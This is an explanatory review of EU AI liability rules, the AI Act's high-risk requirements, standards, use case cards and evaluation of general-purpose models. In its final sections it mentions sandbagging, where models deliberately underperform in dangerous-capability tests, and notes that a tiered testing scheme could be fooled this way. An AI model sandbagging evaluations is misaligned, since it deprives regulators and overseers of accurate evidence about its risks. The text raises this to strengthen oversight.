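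The vision model may have mistaken the pushchair for part of the banner. Vandals may have put stickers on the banner to confuse the model, or someone may have jammed the sensors or hacked a control unit. An earlier mistake may also have led to the collision. The supplier may have raised the detection threshold because false alarms were leaving parts of the street uncleaned, a trade-off engineers also face with pedestrian detectors. Or the supplier may have been late with a safety update, the operator may have failed to install it, or the employee may not have supervised the fleet properly.

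The family could therefore have a claim against the robot's manufacturer, the suppliers of its AI components, the city or its contractor, or an attacker who may never be identified.

To seek compensation, the family hires an expert, who gets the logs and finds that the pushchair is missing from the robot's list of detected objects. The raw sensor data look normal, which makes jamming unlikely. The expert can link the failed detection to the robot's decision to keep moving, and this may be enough for a preliminary case.

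According to the authors, the expert may be unable to show which part of the input led to the harmful output. The defendant can show that the robot would have stopped in almost the same scene under slightly different light. The expert also cannot rule out other explanations, such as an unbraked pushchair suddenly rolling towards the robot.

The last example is rather weak. A recording good enough to show that the sensors worked should often show whether the pushchair moved. If the model no longer learns, an expert with the exact software version could also run the recorded images through it again with the banner replaced by a plain wall. If the model then detected the pushchair, that would be strong evidence that the banner mattered, even if the model's inner workings stayed obscure.

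It is harder to say whether missing a camouflaged pushchair counts as a defect. The family could point to a safer design without explaining the vision model. The robot already carries lidar, and the authors mention that an update using distance data would have let it detect the pushchair's solid shape, though they do not develop this into an argument for the family.

In the second case, a delivery drone hits a child who runs towards it as it lands, then crashes into a parked car. The expert's task is hardest if a single model turns raw sensor data into rotor commands, because there may be no list of detected objects to check. In the third case, a school robot that supports autistic children causes harm in one of three ways: it hits a child with dark skin whom it failed to perceive, it hits an autistic child who behaves unexpectedly, or it adapts so well to a child that the child becomes dependent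 on it. Continuous learning is central only in this case, and a court may doubt that the provider could have foreseen the result.

### How much the cases prove

The authors conclude that lawmakers should ease the burden of proof for victims of AI. Their cases only partly support this, because they chose situations in which proof would be hard and so cannot show how often real victims would fail to prove their claims. In 2022 the European Commission knew of no court case in which the problem had arisen, and explained that most of the systems concerned were not yet on the market.

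The paper also does not compare AI systems with ordinary machines. Of the eight possible explanations for the robot's collision, only the camouflage error, the stickers and perhaps the raised threshold have much to do with machine learning. Hacking, late updates and poor supervision can affect any connected machine with several suppliers. The authors say that complexity is not unique to AI. Their cases therefore support helping the victims of all complex products at least as strongly as they support a special law on AI.

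The cases also do not show which remedy is best. The paper mentions reversing the burden of proof, presumptions that the defendant can rebut, and strict liability, but leaves the choice to further research.

### The AI Liability Directive

The paper cites web pages consulted on 27 September 2022, the day before the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (Fernández-Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2023), a set of slides about the paper, lists the Commission's justice department as a collaborator. The paper therefore looks more like technical support for a policy in preparation than an independent test of it.

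The proposal kept fault-based liability but made causation easier to prove. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022), victims would have to show that someone had breached a duty relevant to the harm, and that a causal link with the AI system's performance was reasonably likely. The court could then presume that the breach had caused the damage, unless the defendant proved otherwise, for example by identifying a different cause. The presumption could have helped the baby's family if the city had ignored the instructions for updates. It would have helped much less if the vision model had failed for unexplained reasons, because the family would still have had to prove that someone breached a duty.

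Some opponents of the directive saw no gap in existing law. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* quotes a Liberal member of the European Parliament (MEP) who had heard from many stakeholders that the law already covered every known case. Axel Voss, the MEP in charge of the proposal, replied that it would harmonise 27 different national laws. The known cases are also weak evidence when few of the products are on sale and victims who cannot prove their claim may never go to court.

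The European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) listed possible harm to innovation among critics' concerns. In Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive*, a member of Voss's staff answers that liability rules apply only after harm has occurred and so add no design requirements. This is formally correct, but a company that expects to be sued will still spend money on records and insurance. Uncertainty about liability can also discourage companies from using AI. A 2020 survey cited in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) ranked liability among the three main barriers to the use of AI by European companies.

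Other critics wanted a stronger law. Parliament had asked in 2020 for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament, Bertolini (2025) recommended a similar regime with a single responsible operator. Bertolini considered the original proposal worse than no legislation, according to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025). Under strict liability, the baby's family would not need any inquiry into the vision model, but a careful operator may have to pay first for a manufacturer's mistake.

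According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, EU governments showed little interest in the proposal, and some people doubted it was needed once the EU was also revising its product liability rules. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement", as Mason Hayes & Curran's *AI Liability* (2025) reports. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

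The dispute is still going on. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green MEPs called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. The Act regulates how companies develop, sell and use AI systems, but it does not give an injured person a right to compensation.

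### The new Product Liability Directive

The revision of the product liability rules did become law, as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which counts software as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, even if they cause an accident years later.

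Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But once they have presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. In some circumstances the court must also presume a defect or a causal link, which the defendant can rebut. The last column of the table is inferred from the directive's text, because the paper does not discuss these presumptions and no court has yet applied them to an accident like the cleaning robot's.

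| The court presumes | When | Cleaning robot (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Applies if the manufacturer withholds the logs |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm | Applies only if there is such a rule and the family can prove the breach |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Probably applies, since the robot hit a parked pushchair in a pedestrian street |
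| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect | Applies once the family establishes a defect in obstacle detection |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | May apply, since the model is opaque and the logs show that it missed the pushchair |

The presumption for obvious malfunctions would help the family most, because they would not need to know why the robot failed. The manufacturer could object that a camouflaged pushchair is not an ordinary circumstance. The family could then rely on the last presumption in the table, and the expert's incomplete findings might be enough for it.

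If the robot was defective, the manufacturer could not reduce its liability by blaming the vandals' stickers. It also could not escape liability by showing that the robot was safe when sold, if the defect came from a later software update under its control. It would have difficulty using the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time, because the paper describes the use of distance data as a remedy.

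The directive does not cover a city that only operates the robots. If the city failed to install an update, the family would have to prove under national law that the city was at fault, without the presumption in the withdrawn proposal.

In autonomous vehicle cases, the directive lets an insurer that has taken over a victim's rights bring the claim. However, a court might not find proof excessively difficult for a large insurer with its own engineers. The directive eases the burden of proof because manufacturers "are better informed than the injured person", as quoted by the National Law Review, and this reason is weaker when the claimant is also a large company.

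Each EU country must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at the firm Reed Smith, found in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had published drafts, and the other twelve had not. The Finnish and Swedish drafts left out the word "excessive" before "difficulties", which could make the last presumption easier to use. Lanphear and colleagues question whether the directive permits this. Sweden will miss the deadline if its parliament follows the committee that backed the new law in November, because the proposed starting date is 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Until a country adopts its law, victims there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

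## The AI Act's requirements, documentation and standards, 2023 to 2026

Liability law compensates people after an accident, whereas the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems (Articles 8 to 15) apply before a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) puts the system on the market. A system may be high-risk because of its use, such as sorting job applications (Annex III). It may also be high-risk because it is a regulated product (such as a toy), or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment (Annex I).

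| Article | Subject | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Compliance | Meet the requirements below, in view of the system's intended purpose and the state of the art |
| 9 | Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, and reduce them to an acceptable level |
| 10 | Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and check it for harmful biases |
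| 11 | Technical documentation | Write it before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
| 13 | Transparency | Supply instructions that let the organisations using the system interpret its output |
| 14 | Human oversight | Design the system so that people can monitor, overrule and stop it |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each |

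Most of these articles state an aim and leave the method open. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not define it. Suppose a provider sells software that watches students through a webcam during an exam and alerts a supervisor to possible cheating. A standard could require the provider to measure how often the software flags honest students, with separate measurements for students with dark skin or glasses, and to test a minimum number of people in each group. An auditor could then repeat the measurement.

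A harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission to the European standards bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee on AI writes a draft, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it. The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal. If it does, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. Providers may use another method, but must then show that it satisfies the law.

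### Use case cards

Before dealing with these requirements, a provider needs to know whether its system is high-risk. *Use case cards* (2024), by Hupont, Fernández-Llorca, Sandra Baldassarri of the University of Zaragoza, and Emilia Gómez, presents a form designed to help with that decision.

Most existing documentation forms describe an AI model's training data, accuracy and known weaknesses. But the same object detector can help a car recognise pedestrians or help the police count people at a demonstration, and the Act treats these uses differently. Hupont and colleagues therefore document the intended use. They compared seven methods and found that none recorded the type of product or whether the AI was a safety component, although both can determine the risk level.

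The card has a diagram with a table next to it. The diagram shows the system as a box, its functions as ovals inside the box, and the people who deal with it as stick figures outside. It uses UML, a standard notation for drawing software that engineers have used for more than 25 years. The authors adapted the table from a common software template by adding fields for the Act. The example below is their card for a phone app that describes a scene to a blind or partially sighted person.

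| Field | Entry for the scene narrator |
|---|---|
| Context of use | The user wears camera goggles connected to a phone and has registered some familiar faces |
| Scope | Describe the surrounding objects, text and people aloud |
| UN development goals | Good health; reduced inequalities |
| Type of product | Software |
| Safety component | No |
| Application areas | Social assistance; remote biometric identification |
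| Main user | A person with a visual impairment |
| Others affected | Familiar people and strangers in the picture |
| Main course | Detect objects and people, read text, recognise faces, compose and speak a description |
| If something fails | Ask the user to take a poor photo again |
| Open issues, including misuse | Not for sighted users; the provider keeps no images and does no marketing with the data |

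Three fields on the form indicate the risk level: type of product, safety component and application area. The first two raise no concern here, and neither does social assistance as the paper classifies it, but face recognition does because remote biometric identification is on the high-risk list. The paper points out that a provider who wants to sell the app as low-risk should remove that function. The form is most useful in cases like this, where one entry leads directly to a design decision.

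The authors worked from drafts of the Act, and their template has no field for an exemption in the final law. Article 6(3) now exempts some systems on the Annex III list if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Another of the paper's cards, for a camera that detects drowsy drivers, classes the system as high-risk because it is part of a safety component of the car. The high-risk requirements do not apply directly to cars, so this classification is little guide to the provider's duties, but the template marks cars in the same way as toys and lifts.

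Six people designed the card at a two-day workshop: two Commission policy experts with legal backgrounds, three of its scientific officers and an outside UML specialist. Eleven scientists who contribute to EU digital policy then looked at three completed cards and answered a questionnaire. Their average ratings, on scales from 1 to 5, were 4.09 for ease of understanding, 4.18 for fit with the Act and 3.82 for usefulness in assessing risk. Five of the eleven thought an important field was missing. Some could not tell the "AI system" from its "use cases", which the authors attribute to inexperience with UML.

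The questionnaire study collected opinions about finished cards. Participants did not have to fill one in for an unfamiliar system, and the researchers did not check whether readers arrived at the correct risk level. The paper's conclusion that the card has proved useful to providers goes too far, since no providers took part. The researchers planned to test the card with providers later.

*AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) presents a broader form. Fernández Llorca is not among the paper's seven authors. The AI Card has nine sections, which cover what the earlier card does and add components, personal data, human involvement, test results, planned changes and a summary of the risks. A machine-readable version lets software search many cards or update one when a safeguard changes. A use case card helps decide whether a system is high-risk, while an AI Card summarises much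 of what a provider must document if it is. In a first survey, 23 students gave the AI Card a usability score of 66.3 out of 100, slightly below the 68 that usability researchers usually treat as average.

### Explanations, terms and IEEE standards

Fernández Llorca is fourth of eleven authors on *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues, 2023). The paper concludes that the proposed Act neither required explainable AI nor banned opaque models, whose decisions nobody can fully explain. The proposal relied instead on documentation, information for users and human oversight. He and his co-authors considered this sensible because current explanation techniques have serious limitations.

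The 2021 report on autonomous vehicles had gone further by recommending explainability as a condition of approval. The two positions are compatible, since a regulator may want more evidence about a car than about other high-risk systems. Article 86 of the final Act also gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions about them, but it does not require the model itself to be explainable.

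With Gómez, Ignacio Sánchez and Gabriele Mazzini, Fernández Llorca also compared what "AI system", "general-purpose AI system", "foundation model" and "generative AI" mean in the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions of the Act. They wanted engineers and lawyers to read these terms in the same way. The wording affects who has to comply, because a model is one part of a system and different companies may supply the model and the system. The final law has separate rules for "general-purpose AI models" and does not use the term "foundation model".

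Fernández Llorca was also one of ten authors of a 2023 update from AI Watch, the Commission's AI monitoring project, on standards from the engineering association IEEE. They examined how well these standards could support the Act and found material that European standards writers could use to fill gaps.

### Late standards

Fernández Llorca's JRC colleagues wrote two other documents on this subject without him. In a 2023 analysis of the European standards bodies' work plan, they found the international standards on AI risk management insufficient for the Act, according to Golpayegani and colleagues. The main guidance standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, without reference to harm to individuals, so a company could follow it carefully and still manage only the risks to its own business. In a 2024 brief, they call for standards that address people's health, safety and rights,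 and that are specific enough for someone to check compliance.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management, which falls under Article 17 rather than Articles 8 to 15. Much of the work was still in draft in December 2026. Golpayegani and colleagues noted in 2024 that the draft request included no standard on documenting data, models or systems. Cards like theirs were meant to help fill that gap.

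The EU responded to the delay with an amendment in July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It postpones the requirements for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products by a year, to August 2028. This gives companies time to work with finished standards, but people affected by the systems must wait up to 16 months longer for the protection.

Critics object to the method as well as the delay. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that the real rule-making under the Act would take place in the standards bodies. These are private associations, and large companies can afford to send more experts to their meetings than consumer groups can. The European Parliament cannot veto a harmonised standard. The objection is strongest where a technical choice involves a value judgement, such as how many more false accusations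 one group of students may face than another.

Public access to the standards is another problem. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case mainly about toy safety, that the public interest required access to harmonised standards because they are part of EU law. The ruling concerned finished standards, but the important decisions happen during drafting. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked for more transparency in the process.

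The Commission replies that the standards are voluntary and that the law itself sets the requirements. The Commission also told CEN and CENELEC to involve small firms, civil society and experts in fundamental rights, and it reviews each standard before citing it. If the standards are late or inadequate, it can issue its own common specifications.

The last two points have some merit, but calling the standards "voluntary" understates the pressure to comply. The provider of the scene narrator, for instance, may assess its own face recognition if it applies harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise, Article 43 requires an outside body to assess it. A small company would therefore have a strong reason to follow the standard even if it thought another method was better.

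### General-purpose models

A use case card cannot classify a general-purpose AI model, because such a model has no single intended purpose. The Act therefore regulates the model itself. Some models pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights, and since August 2025 their providers have had to evaluate and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Engineers often estimate this number for a language model as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of adjustable parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold.

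Fernández Llorca helped coordinate a pool of 15 outside experts on these rules, and edited the six studies they published in October 2025. The Joint Research Centre reports that the work informed the Commission's guidelines for providers. The proposals are the experts' own, and the editors state that the proposals represent neither the Commission's position nor the editors'.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider training computation the best indicator available before a model's release and propose using it to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They acknowledge that it has become less reliable, partly because models now gain ability from extra computation while answering. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose combining scores from several benchmarks, comparing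 the result with that of a reference model and updating the method every six months.

Two of the studies deal with which models the rules cover. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes deciding whether a model is general-purpose by testing it in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring how much a modification changes a model's behaviour, or estimating this from the amount of retraining. Neither study sets a threshold, which is the decision that matters most to a company, so the Commission would still have to set one.

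The remaining two papers consider factors other than general ability. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose counting the people who use a model directly, since a bias in a mediocre but popular model can affect millions. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) warns that a model below the frontier may still help with a cyberattack. To save money, however, Vanschoren would reserve the most demanding safety tests for models that are highly capable or meant for high-risk fields. Unless cheaper tests cover the rest, this could miss models below the frontier that pose such a risk.

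Several of these proposals depend on benchmarks, which Fernández Llorca and six JRC colleagues had criticised earlier that year in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025). They reviewed about 100 publications and grouped the problems under nine headings. In one case, a program seemed to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays but had learned to detect the drain that doctors insert to treat them. In another, GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems published before 5 September 2021 but none published later, which suggests it had memorised the answers. Models can also deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

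The review covers papers that mainly criticise benchmarks, so it cannot show how common each fault is. The authors conclude that benchmarks cannot be the main evidence that a model is safe. They say regulators need a standard way to judge whether a benchmark is trustworthy more than they need standard benchmarks.

Better tests usually cost more, and EU law does not let a regulator impose an excessive burden. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) turn this principle into a three-step test. An evaluation is suitable if it provides at least a minimum of useful information about the risk. It is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. It is balanced if its burden, including cost and intrusion into the provider's business, does not clearly outweigh the information it provides. The 22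 authors, who include Fernández Llorca and Gómez, write in a personal capacity.

Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is a cheap test that shows the model the relevant code. Success therefore proves little, but a model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack. BountyBench is more realistic and harder to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to be the most expensive. All three can be necessary, each for a different level of certainty. A regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if the result or other evidence suggests a higher risk.

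The article ranks the tests without measuring their costs or information value, and notes that methods for doing so still need research. The step-by-step approach also assumes that a model that fails the easy test was not sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. The article does not discuss this possibility, although Eriksson and colleagues, again including Fernández Llorca and Gómez, had described it a year earlier. A regulator would need evidence that the failure was genuine before skipping the more expensive tests.
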